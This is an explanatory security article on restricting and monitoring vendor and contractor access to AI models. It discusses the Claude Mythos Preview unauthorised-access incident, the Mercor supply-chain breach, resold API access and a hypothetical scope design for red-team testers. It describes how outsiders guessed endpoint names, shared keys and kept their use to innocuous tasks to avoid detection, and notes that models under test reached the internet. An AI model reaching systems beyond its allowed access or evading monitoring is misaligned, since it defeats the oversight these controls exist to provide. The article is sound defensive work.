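# Least privilege, telemetry and behavioural monitoring for vendor access to AI systems

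## Who the vendors are, what they can reach and how access goes wrong

Least privilege, telemetry and behavioural monitoring are security controls for people who already have permission to be inside a system. In the AI industry, they matter most for the outside firms that AI companies let in. A developer, the company that builds an AI model and decides who can access it, rarely does all the work itself. It pays other firms to write and grade training data, test new models before release, run the models on rented computers and supply ordinary business software. It also lets chosen customers try a model early. Here, "vendor" means any of these firms, including its contractors and subcontractors. The term also covers the early customers, although they are buyers.

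Every vendor needs some access to do its job, and anyone with access can misuse it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it warned investors about state-backed hackers and insiders, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The insiders could be people who take a job under a false identity, or employees whom outsiders pressure into handing over data. A vendor's staff fall somewhere between outside hackers and insiders, because they have valid access to the developer's systems but work for another company, under its hiring checks and office rules.

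### What there is to reach

Most vendors get a model endpoint, which is a network address where a program sends a request and gets the model's answer back. A person with endpoint access can use the model but cannot copy it, and the developer can cut the connection at any time. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and together they make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines for good. Three other kinds of access fall between these extremes: access to the source code of the developer's software, to users' conversations with the model, and to the logs, which record who used which system and when.

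Safeguards complicate this ordering. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with breaking into a computer, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. An endpoint for a version with these safeguards off gives the same type of access as an ordinary endpoint, but the same person can do far more harm with it.

Data annotators write example answers for a model to learn from and grade the answers it gives. They typically see prompts, outputs and the developer's grading instructions, and can sometimes query a model still in training through an endpoint. Mercor, a startup that recruits people for this kind of work, serves several leading developers, so one vendor can hold material from competing companies.

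Outside evaluators and red-teamers (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) need access to models before release. Some also need the safeguards turned off, because refusals would keep them from measuring how much damage a model could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately ran models without cyber safeguards in an outside firm's test environment and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

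With early-access customers, the main difficulty is the number of people. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model for defensive security work, began in April 2026 with about fifty organisations. By late May it had roughly 200 in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Each organisation has to decide which of its employees get access.

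Hosting and support firms vary more than any other group in what they can reach. A cloud company that runs a model has to hold the weights on its machines. A firm that answers customer complaints needs to read some user conversations. A supplier of sales or personnel software may never have access to a model, but intruders can still use its product to get into the company's systems. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed an intrusion through business software from an outside supplier. According to *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, the company said that the intrusion exposed its sales, personnel and IT systems, but that the intruders had not reached user messages, source code or weights. Anthropic closed the access the same day and switched the software off.

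### Authentication, authorisation and logs

A well-built system makes two separate checks when a request arrives. The first, authentication, establishes who is asking. The person or program proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a hardware key that plugs into a laptop, or an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another, and an API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The key usually works for anyone who has it, so if a contractor pastes it into a chat, everyone in the chat can make requests that look exactly like the contractor's.

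Authorisation comes after authentication and determines whether an account may take a particular action. An account's scope is everything it may do, on which resources, under what conditions and until when. Authorisation can fail even when authentication works. For example, if an evaluator has a genuine key for testing one model, but nobody has written a rule restricting the key to that model, the system will also answer requests for other models made with the same key.

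Some services rely on a weaker protection, an unpublished address. This keeps casual visitors away, but engineers name things by pattern, so someone who has seen the addresses of five earlier models has a fair chance of guessing the sixth. An unpublished address is neither authentication nor authorisation, and an endpoint that depends on one has no real defence against somebody who already holds a working key.

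Logs alone do not prevent misuse. For each request, the system records the time, account, source network address, model and possibly the content. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct what happened, provided that the records exist and each account belongs to one person. If five people share a key, the log shows their requests as coming from a single user.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

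News reports tend to use "breach" whenever the wrong person uses a system. It helps to separate misuse by an authorised person, a shared or stolen credential, and a fault in the vendor's own environment, because each requires a different response from the developer.

Authorised people can misuse access by using their own valid credentials for the wrong purpose. An annotator might copy out confidential instructions, or a tester might let friends try an unreleased model. In June 2026, Cyber Security News (2026) reported an allegation of this sort, that someone had resold access to a test model with the identifier claude-oceanus-v1-p within hours of its reaching approved red-teamers. The access was reportedly sold at a premium through a proxy service based in China. The claim is weakly supported, and VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* (2026) pointed out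 that Anthropic had not confirmed any such resale on the record. The reseller, if there was one, could as easily have been a thief with a tester's key as a tester.

When a credential is shared or stolen, the account's rightful owner may have been careless or may have done nothing wrong. Access gained this way is resold. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated services that Chinese developers call "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, the services advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and keep their prices down partly by using stolen credentials. To the AI developer, a request made through such a service with a stolen key appears to come from a legitimate account.

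Material held on a vendor's machines depends on the vendor's defences, which can fail even when no account holder misbehaves. Some failures come from misconfiguration. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that in 2026 a mistake involving the testing firm Irregular left Anthropic's models with a route to the open internet during security exercises. Other failures are caused by attackers, as at Mercor.

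The Mercor breach ran through a chain of suppliers. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Hackers called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and a different group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, its chosen target. Tom's Hardware, in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, reported an alleged haul of about four terabytes, including the profiles and personal information of people Mercor had recruited. Mercor also handled data from AI developers. Meta paused its contracts with the firm, and several class actions followed. If a developer's data was in that haul, running its own systems flawlessly would not have prevented the loss, and its logs would probably have held no trace of the theft because it happened on another company's machines.

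These failures need different remedies. The developer can deal with a dishonest contractor by closing one account. If a key is stolen, the developer has to replace it and find out who else had it. After a breach at the vendor, the developer may have to cut off the entire firm, including its honest staff, and assume that whatever the vendor knew is now public. An incident can also involve more than one of these failures, as the best-known case of vendor access gone wrong probably did.

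### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so because, in testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and had written working programs to exploit them. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic provided the model through Project Glasswing to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about forty other organisations.

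Limiting access to fifty organisations can still leave many people with access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the partner firms probably had access, and that this number alone made a leak almost inevitable. His explanation is plausible in general but may be wrong in this case, because the people who got in reportedly came through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and no report has identified that contractor as a Glasswing partner.

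Bloomberg made the story public on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had viewed. The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. They do this partly with bots that search GitHub and other unsecured sites for details developers have left exposed.

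Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces passages in which Bloomberg's source described how the group got in. The source worked for an Anthropic contractor and had gained permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software from a company for which they had done contract work testing the models. Bloomberg did not name the company, for security reasons. The group did not know the location of Mythos, so it made an educated guess based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed details of that format. By this account, the group was using Mythos on the day of the announcement.

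Mercor's part in the affair was therefore indirect. The stolen data reportedly supplied a naming pattern, which few companies would think to classify as secret, and which became useful once someone with a working account wanted to know where to use it. Nobody has reported that the data contained a key to Mythos.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the source backed the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had a working connection in April, but it cannot show how or when they got it. On those points, outsiders depend on the source's word and on documents that only Bloomberg has seen. The account is first-hand, but the source was describing their own conduct and had every reason to present the group as harmless.

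Other outlets added details that are harder to confirm. SiliconANGLE wrote that the users got in with the credentials of the member who worked for the contractor, and The Decoder gave a similar account. The passages on Slashdot mention only "access", so they leave unclear whether one person ran the model for everybody or the whole group logged in on one account. *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (Hackread, 2026) attributed to Bloomberg a finding that unauthorised users had exploited the shared accounts and API keys of vendors with penetration-testing access (penetration testing is the practice of breaking into a client's system to find its weak points). The passages on Slashdot don't include this finding, and it should stay in doubt until someone closer to the events repeats it. Alger (2026), in Security Magazine, quoted Shane Fry, the chief technology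 officer of RunSafe Security, as saying that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Fry is also an outsider to the case. If he is right, the contractor's credential was valid for its intended use, but no authorisation rule limited it to particular models.

These uncertainties affect how to classify the case. If the contractor alone operated the model, an authorised person misused access. If the contractor passed round a key, the group also shared a credential. Both versions involve the Mercor breach, a fault in a different vendor's environment.

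The group used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks. According to the source, the group's members avoided cybersecurity tasks and had the model do things like build simple websites, to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but there is no public confirmation of this. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, fourteen days after the announcement.

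An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was looking into "a report claiming unauthorised access" to the model through "one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. The company added that it had no evidence that the activity extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, a provisional finding given that this was the first day of press coverage. Anthropic thus confirmed that it was investigating alleged access through a vendor but, read strictly, did not confirm that the access had taken place. It also did not confirm the date, the guessed address, the connection with Mercor or the other unreleased models.

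Anthropic does not appear to have published anything more definite since, or to have named the vendor. Its security post of 31 August covers a separate problem, incidents in which models under test reached outside computers. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that the White House had restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to one of them, Mythos 5. That allegation is unconfirmed, and no public evidence connects it with the Discord group.

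*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, collects comments that practitioners made before any official account of the incident. Jake Williams took the two weeks as proof that Anthropic was not detecting the intruders, which he called irresponsible if the model was as dangerous as the company implied. This is the natural reading, though Anthropic has never said publicly whether it noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. Summer Fowler recommended isolating vendors from one another, issuing credentials that expire quickly, and keeping logs that show which model a person accessed and why.

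Her list overlaps heavily with the controls that specialists usually propose for vendor access, each of which covers a different question about the contractor's account. Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. It determines what the account could reach, and whether a correct guess at an address would have led anywhere. Telemetry is the set of records that systems produce automatically about who did what, when and from where. Anyone trying to learn what the account did during those fourteen days would need it. Behavioural monitoring is the analysis of telemetry for signs that an authorised account is being misused. Those signs are hard to spot when an evaluator's account is asking a model to build a simple website.

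## What least privilege means and how a vendor's scope is designed

Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were writing about large computers shared by many people, and they mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that if few programs have a privilege, investigators have fewer to check when someone misuses it.

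US government agencies use a newer wording. Control AC-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits users to access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Because the tasks must be assigned, a vendor's tester who is curious about another model, or even has a good idea for testing it, has no need for access in this sense until someone with authority assigns the work.

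AC-6 also has enhancements, which are stricter rules that an organisation can add. One bars people outside the organisation from having privileged access, meaning the powers of a system administrator. However, NIST counts contractors, guest researchers and staff on loan as insiders when the organisation gives them the status of employees, so a developer that gives a vendor's engineer this status can make them an administrator without breaking the rule. Another enhancement requires the organisation to check regularly whether people still need their privileges and remove any they don't.

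Need-to-know, a military rule that Saltzer and Schroeder's paper gives as an example of least privilege, is narrower because it covers only information. Least privilege also covers actions, such as deleting a file, changing a setting or starting a program. For example, an engineer at a hosting firm may need to restart the machine that runs a model without needing to read anything on it.

Separation of duties concerns how an organisation divides powers among people. Even if every account has only the access its task requires, the division can be bad, for example if one person's job is both to grant access and to check the records of its use. NIST's control AC-5 calls for splitting those two jobs, so that a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice.

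Zero trust concerns when and where a system checks a request. Older networks checked people at the edge and then trusted them inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares this to an airport where everyone who has passed security is treated as safe. A zero-trust system is designed as if an attacker were already in the terminal, with a checkpoint as close as possible to each gate. Least privilege concerns what the rule at each checkpoint allows, and a developer can implement either one without the other. A system that checks every request against the rule "testers may use all models" follows zero trust but not least privilege, because the rule is too broad.

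### Writing a permission down

Policies tend to describe access in phrases like "model access for evaluators", which are too vague to enforce. A permission becomes precise when someone fills in five fields:

permission = (account, action, resource, condition, expiry)

For example, the permission (tester 17, send a prompt, model A, from a company laptop, Friday of week six) lets one person do one thing to one model from one kind of machine until a known date. An empty field takes its widest value, so a permission with no condition works from anywhere, and one with no expiry works forever.

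Excess privilege then has a simple definition:

excess privilege = permissions granted − permissions needed

The minus sign here means removing one set from another. Permissions can partly overlap, so it helps to treat each one as the set of requests it allows. Suppose 40 testers need one model for six weeks, but the developer puts them on a server with six models and lets their accounts run for a year. The developer has granted 40 × 6 × 52 = 12,480 account-model-weeks of access. The testers need only 40 × 1 × 6 = 240, less than 2% of that. The other 12,240 are excess, even if no tester does anything wrong.

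A count like this doesn't reflect how dangerous each permission is. Two hundred unnecessary permissions to query an old public model matter less than one unnecessary permission to copy weights. The formula also depends on somebody knowing which permissions the job requires, which is often a guess at the start of a project.

The reverse subtraction gives the permissions that people need but don't have. People complain about missing permissions within hours but don't complain about excess privilege, so missing permissions get corrected faster.

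### Roles, attributes and temporary access

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "outside tester", and then assigns people to the role. Giving 40 people five permissions each would take 200 separate grants. With a role, the administrator makes five grants and adds 40 names. The drawback is that everyone in the role has the same permissions. If only three testers need to upload files, the administrator must either let all 40 do so or create another role. A company that always creates another role ends up with more roles than it can keep track of.

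Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, using facts about the account, the device, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might allow a prompt if the tester's project matches the model's project, the company manages the laptop and the end date has not passed. NIST's zero-trust guidance lists installed software, network location, time of day and previously observed behaviour among the facts a rule can use. One such rule can cover all 40 people and still treat them differently, but it depends on accurate facts. If a tester leaves the vendor and nobody tells the developer, the system still treats that person as current staff.

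Just-in-time access removes standing permission. A person requests access when a task comes up, gets it for perhaps an hour, and loses it automatically. When a human must approve the request, this is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called a prescript, a rule people must follow before getting access, which forces someone to consider whether they need it. The method suits rare and powerful actions, such as an outside engineer repairing a machine that holds model weights, but would be impractical for a tester who sends 300 prompts a day. Most sensible designs combine methods, using roles to determine who is eligible, attributes to check each request, and just-in-time grants for exceptions.

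### A scope for forty testers

In a hypothetical example, a developer hires a vendor whose 40 testers will spend six weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of one unreleased model. Each tester sends about 300 prompts a day, so the group sends about 12,000 a day and 360,000 over the 30 working days.

The design starts from a list of tasks, because people given a list of systems tend to tick everything that might be useful. The testers send prompts, read the answers, reread their own earlier conversations and file reports on what they find. The two testers who lead the team also read everyone's reports. Each permission must be necessary for a task on this list, and none of the tasks requires access to source code, users' conversations or another model.

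Each tester then gets a personal account and a hardware key. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines the account as the unit of accountability and calls an account that several people use a "protection group". If five testers share an account, nobody can limit, question or remove one of them without doing the same to all five.

The model has its own endpoint, and the testers' keys work only there, so a tester who correctly guesses another model's address still can't access that model.

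The Mythos Preview case shows why every key on the system needs its own limits, including keys meant only for the developer's software. Anthropic has since confirmed an incident that matches that case in month, model and length. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a company safety report described how a handful of people working for Anthropic's labelling firms used a security weakness to get an API key and reach models their jobs did not cover. If this is the same incident, limits on the contractors' own accounts would not have been enough, because they were using a key the developer had never meant them to have.

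The testers work on managed laptops, which the developer configures and can lock remotely. The endpoint accepts requests only from those laptops, so a key that someone copies to a home computer or sells will not work. A tester can still photograph the screen or let a friend use the laptop.

The scope also caps each person at 450 prompts a day, 50% more than the expected 300. Without a cap, a script that sends one prompt a second would send 86,400 in a day. The cap has to apply to each person because one account could use up a shared allowance of 18,000 a day.

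Even so, the cap leaves each tester 150 spare prompts a day, or 180,000 across the project, which could be used for anything. The cap prevents bulk copying of the model's answers and makes resale unprofitable, but it won't stop a tester from running a few prompts for a friend. The designer also has to limit prompt length, since one prompt can hold a short question or a hundred pages of text.

All of these permissions expire automatically on the last Friday. Until then, the vendor's manager confirms the list of names every Monday, and any account whose name is missing stops working that day, so people who leave in week two don't keep their access until the end.

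Some testers will need more than the standard scope, for example to repeat a prompt 900 times and measure how often the model refuses. The tester requests an exception, giving the task, the extra permission needed and an end date. A developer employee who doesn't run the testing project decides on the request, because the person running it is under pressure to finish on time and might approve shortcuts. The exception expires automatically, like the rest of the vendor's access.

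The system refuses any access the designer has not listed. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for this default still holds up. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that blocks access lets in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. Here the default keeps the testers away from the weights and the logs. The logs hold other people's conversations. A tester who could read them would also learn what the developer records, and one who could edit them could remove evidence of their own actions.

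A vendor may want to bring in a subcontractor halfway through. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for when someone with access authorises someone else. In this design the vendor cannot do that, because it has no permission to create accounts or keys. Instead, it sends the developer the subcontractor's name, and the developer applies the same checks and terms as it did to the first 40. With only a contract clause, the developer would have to rely on the vendor to disclose the subcontractor.

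When the contract ends, the developer also revokes the vendor's access, closes any open sessions, cancels the keys already issued, collects the laptops and shuts down the endpoint. Somebody then tries an old key to make sure it fails. Expiry dates alone can miss some sessions and keys. Many systems remember a successful login for hours, so a tester whom the vendor dismisses in the morning may still have a working session in the afternoon.

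| Who | May do | On what | Conditions | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 named testers | Send prompts and read answers | One model, on its own endpoint | Managed laptop, hardware key, 450 prompts a day | Last Friday of week six |
| 40 named testers | Reread conversations | Their own only | Managed laptop, hardware key | Last Friday of week six |
| 40 named testers | File reports | The project's folder | Managed laptop, hardware key | Last Friday of week six |
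| Two of the 40, as team leads | Read all reports | The project's folder | Managed laptop, hardware key | Last Friday of week six |
| Anyone at the vendor | Nothing | Logs, weights, other models, creation of accounts | None | Not applicable |

None of this is exotic. The expensive parts are the laptops and the staff time for approving exceptions and checking lists of names.

### How much access evaluators ask for

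The hypothetical testers only send prompts, but real evaluators often ask for more access, with good reason. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by how far an outsider can see inside the model.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all the model's internal calculations. The developer can provide this without handing over the weights, by offering the tools through an API and keeping the model on its own servers.

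Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time that evaluators need. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They match the levels to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The 30 days in the hypothetical scope would meet that standard, while external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week.

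The case for deeper access is that evaluators who only send prompts miss things. They can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model believing it is safe. But an evaluator with next-word probabilities can work out details of the model's design that the developer wants to keep from competitors, and white-box access adds some risk that the evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, least privilege and separation of duties. They consider AL2 feasible today, but know of no case in which outside evaluators have tried white-box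 access on a closed model.

Least privilege takes the task as given, so it doesn't settle this argument. If the task is to find hidden behaviours and that requires white-box tools, white-box access is the least privilege for the task. The principle does rule out giving all 40 people those tools when only four will use them.

The levels measure how much of the model an outsider can see, which matters most for trade secrets and theft. They are not a scale of danger, because even AL1, the lowest, includes the ability to switch off the safety filters and access to "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

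In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the company as well as the model, including its training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and interview its staff. They set out four assurance levels, and think the two highest are not yet feasible. The depth of access depends on the scope of the audit and the confidence it aims for, which is least privilege in substance. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

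### What developers say about their own controls

Developers have published more about protecting model weights than about limiting vendor access. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 Standard safeguards, Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth, two-party authorisation, control over the software on staff computers and formal procedures for making changes.

A bandwidth limit makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a hypothetical one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. At ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, during which somebody might notice. A person reading the model's answers would hardly notice the limit, because text takes up so little space. The limit works against anyone on the network, whatever their permissions, but it protects only the network it covers. If a cloud company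 holds the weights on its own machines, the developer has to get that company to run a similar limit.

Two-party authorisation requires approval from two people. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper illustrates the idea with a lock that needs two keys, as on a bank safe-deposit box. It is useful for vendor access because one of the two approvers can always be an employee of the developer.

Anthropic's security post of August 2026 says the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The post doesn't give the size of the reduction. In a separate security roadmap, Anthropic describes a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including air-gapped operation, in which machines have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic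 built the prototype mostly to learn how much such measures would reduce productivity.

The August post also sets rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, tests should run in a sealed environment with no internet connection except to the model's own API. The API keys should stay outside that environment, and the instructions for each test should state which targets and actions are allowed. These rules are sound, but Anthropic wrote them in response to incidents in which models under test had got out onto the internet, so they deal with what the model might do. They don't include the measures that deal with the vendor's staff, which are named accounts, personal caps, expiry dates and the removal of access for people who leave. Anthropic may well require those in its contracts, but it doesn't say so in the post.

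*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to describe a generic AI developer. Besides the controls above, this developer uses hardware security keys, allows only approved devices, keeps login sessions short for powerful accounts, and puts resources of different sensitivity on separate networks. The description is a composite, and the paper warns against assuming that any particular company does all of this. It also reports that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all raise security requirements as models become more capable, and that all three companies say their practices protect against internal as well as external adversaries.

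According to Carlucci and colleagues, two of Anthropic's risk reports claim protection against unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated ones or state-backed attackers. Vendors that test models for security flaws employ people who break into computer systems for a living, and these people are unlikely to count as unsophisticated insiders.

The same study looked for who is responsible for each control. Public documents describe in some detail how developers enforce access rules, but they don't name anyone who writes or updates those rules. The study notes that such a person may exist without being mentioned publicly. It covers what AI systems inside a company are allowed to access, so it is indirect evidence about vendors. The gap would matter just as much for a vendor's scope, because an enforcement system applies the rules it is given even when they are bad.

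### One permission, countless uses

The design so far depends on each permission corresponding roughly to one use, as it does in ordinary business software. Someone with permission to read one employee's salary can learn that salary and little else. But permission to send prompts to a general-purpose model covers testing the model, doing homework, building a website and writing a program to break into a bank.

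Suppose tester 17 sends one prompt for the project and another that helps a friend attack a company. All five fields of the access rule (account, action, resource, condition and expiry) are the same for both. The prompts differ in their meaning and in what the tester intends to do with the answers, and the rule has no field for either. The developer could add a purpose field and require testers to fill it in. That would give the developer a useful record of what testers claimed, but a dishonest tester would claim to be working.

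Excess privilege is therefore hard to remove where it matters most, because the job requires the same permission that a misuser wants. The hypothetical scope controls who may use the model, how much, when, from which machine and in which version, but it does almost nothing to control what they use it for.

The 1975 paper describes a version of this problem. It distinguishes control over who receives information from control over what they do with it afterwards, using the example of a tax adviser who mustn't pass a client's details to a firm that makes mailing lists. Systems that could enforce control over use were rare and incomplete, and people relied on contracts and penalties. A developer that lets a vendor use a general model is in much the same position.

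One way to narrow a vendor's access is to remove free-text input. The 1975 paper describes "protected subsystems", in which users can reach data only through a few fixed operations. A developer can restrict access to a model in the same way. An annotator who compares answers could see a page with one question, two answers and a button for choosing the better one, and could do very little else with that access. For a fixed set of test questions, the developer could run the questions and send the vendor the results, so the vendor's testers would never use the model directly.

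This works when the developer knows in advance what people will need to ask. Red-teamers don't know in advance, because each prompt depends on the answer to the last one. Banning dangerous subjects wouldn't help either, because those are what red-teamers are there to test. They need the widest version of the permission, and the access system provides the least information about how they use it.

### Granting a capability by choosing the version

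Developers can also narrow the permission by changing how the model responds to prompts. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block a wider range of requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. A classifier here is a separate program that examines the prompt or the answer and can block it.

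The developer has split one entry in the resource field into two, so "may send prompts to Fable 5" and "may send prompts to Mythos 5" are now separate permissions. They differ mainly in one capability, help with offensive computer security. The developer can grant that capability to one account, withhold it from another and withdraw it on a set date. An ordinary access rule can enforce the distinction because it only has to specify which version each account may use.

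A developer can build such versions through training or through filters. A helpful-only model has skipped the training that teaches refusal, so it has its own weights, which the developer has to store and guard separately. Filters sit outside the model, so the developer can switch them on or off for each account and subject without changing the weights. For example, one evaluator can work with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on, while a colleague has the reverse.

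The same convenience creates a risk, because a single setting may be all that separates the ordinary version from the dangerous one. In the labelling-vendor incident that The Next Web described, the contractors had access for roughly two weeks to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. A developer that relies on versions should protect the setting as carefully as it would a key. Only a few people should be able to change it, and none of them should be able to make a change they requested themselves.

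Suppose that eight of the hypothetical vendor's 40 testers work on biology and need those filters off. If all 40 had the unfiltered version, they could send it up to 18,000 prompts a day. Under this method, only the eight have it, so the maximum is 3,600, and the developer knows which accounts to watch. The other 32 use a version that should refuse the worst requests, to the extent that the filters catch them.

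The method cannot separate uses within one subject. A program that demonstrates a flaw helps both the engineer who has to fix it and the criminal who wants to exploit it, so a version with its cyber filters off serves both. It also cannot keep the most capable versions away from vendors, since Anthropic reduces safeguards for outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners. The eight biology testers still have one permission that allows many uses, now including those the filters were meant to block.

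## Why scopes end up wider than the job

The scope for forty testers started from a complete list of their tasks. Few organisations have such a list, and those that guess usually set the scope too wide. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, drew on conversations with security staff and users in finance, health care and other industries. They concluded that excess privilege, which they call over-privilege, is common and a significant source of insider threat. Their evidence is anecdotes from people who stayed anonymous, because admitting to a broken security policy can hurt both the person and the firm. The anecdotes explain well how excess privilege arises, but they can't be used to measure how common it is.

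### Guessing what a task needs

Many access projects begin by gathering managers, users and technical staff to map out all the access people need. A senior security specialist told Sinclair and Smith that this was ludicrous because users don't have the time and, even if they did, couldn't write down all the nuances of how the business runs. Another organisation reported that its users couldn't tell which of their permissions were essential to their jobs.

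The access people need also changes while someone is working it out. Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, cites research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, who followed a business group of 3,000 people that made 1,000 role changes in three months. If a team had spent those months listing who needed what, the finished list could have been wrong for up to a third of the group. Schneier adds that it's much easier to give someone a whole filing cabinet than only the files they need.

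Technical permissions are no easier to predict. Each call a program makes to a cloud service, such as "read this file", requires certain permissions. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* determines the minimum permissions for 707 methods across five services. It reports that Amazon's documentation is inadequate for working out which permissions are needed, and that some example policies, from Amazon and from others, grant too much. An engineer setting up a vendor's account will probably copy one of the examples or the permissions of a colleague with a similar job.

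### Why the guesses err on the wide side

Uncertainty alone would make scopes too narrow about as often as too wide. They come out wide because only the narrow ones bring complaints.

Suppose an administrator setting up an account for a vendor's engineer is unsure about 50 permissions, each of which the engineer has a 10% chance of needing. Refusing them all would interrupt the engineer's work about five times. Granting them all would avoid those interruptions but leave the engineer with about 45 unneeded permissions. The risk from these is small on any given day, and if something goes wrong, the data's owner bears most of the loss.

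Some organisations choose wide scopes deliberately. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician see every patient's records, because refusing access at the wrong moment can kill a patient. In a power-grid control room, anyone present could do anything, since logging in would take too long in an emergency. Both choices are defensible. The same argument is much weaker for an AI developer, because a tester who can't open a folder loses an afternoon at worst, though a manager who has to deliver the test results on Friday may still argue for the wide scope.

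A scope that is too narrow can also produce excess privilege, because people find ways round it. An oil company required a password to enter a refinery's control room, and somebody had written the password on the door so that anyone could get in to shut things down in a fire. The head of information security at a large US corporation reportedly spent the first part of each day working around policies his own group had introduced.

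The most common workaround is to share a password. Users who admitted this to Sinclair and Smith had always done it for a reasonable business purpose, and it was often the quickest or only way to hand a task to a colleague. But sharing a password gives the colleague access to everything the account can do, with no end date. When a team shares an account permanently, the logs become confusing, and the account must have every permission that any member needs. If five people each need two common permissions and two of their own, the shared account needs twelve, so each person has eight more than their work requires.

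### Permissions that outlast their purpose

People ask for the permissions a new task requires, but they rarely ask anyone to remove the old ones. In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. One of its employees had moved from a compliance job, where he monitored trades, to a job where he made them. Each job's permissions were appropriate on their own, but he kept access rights from the first job, and having both sets helped him trade far beyond the bank's limits.

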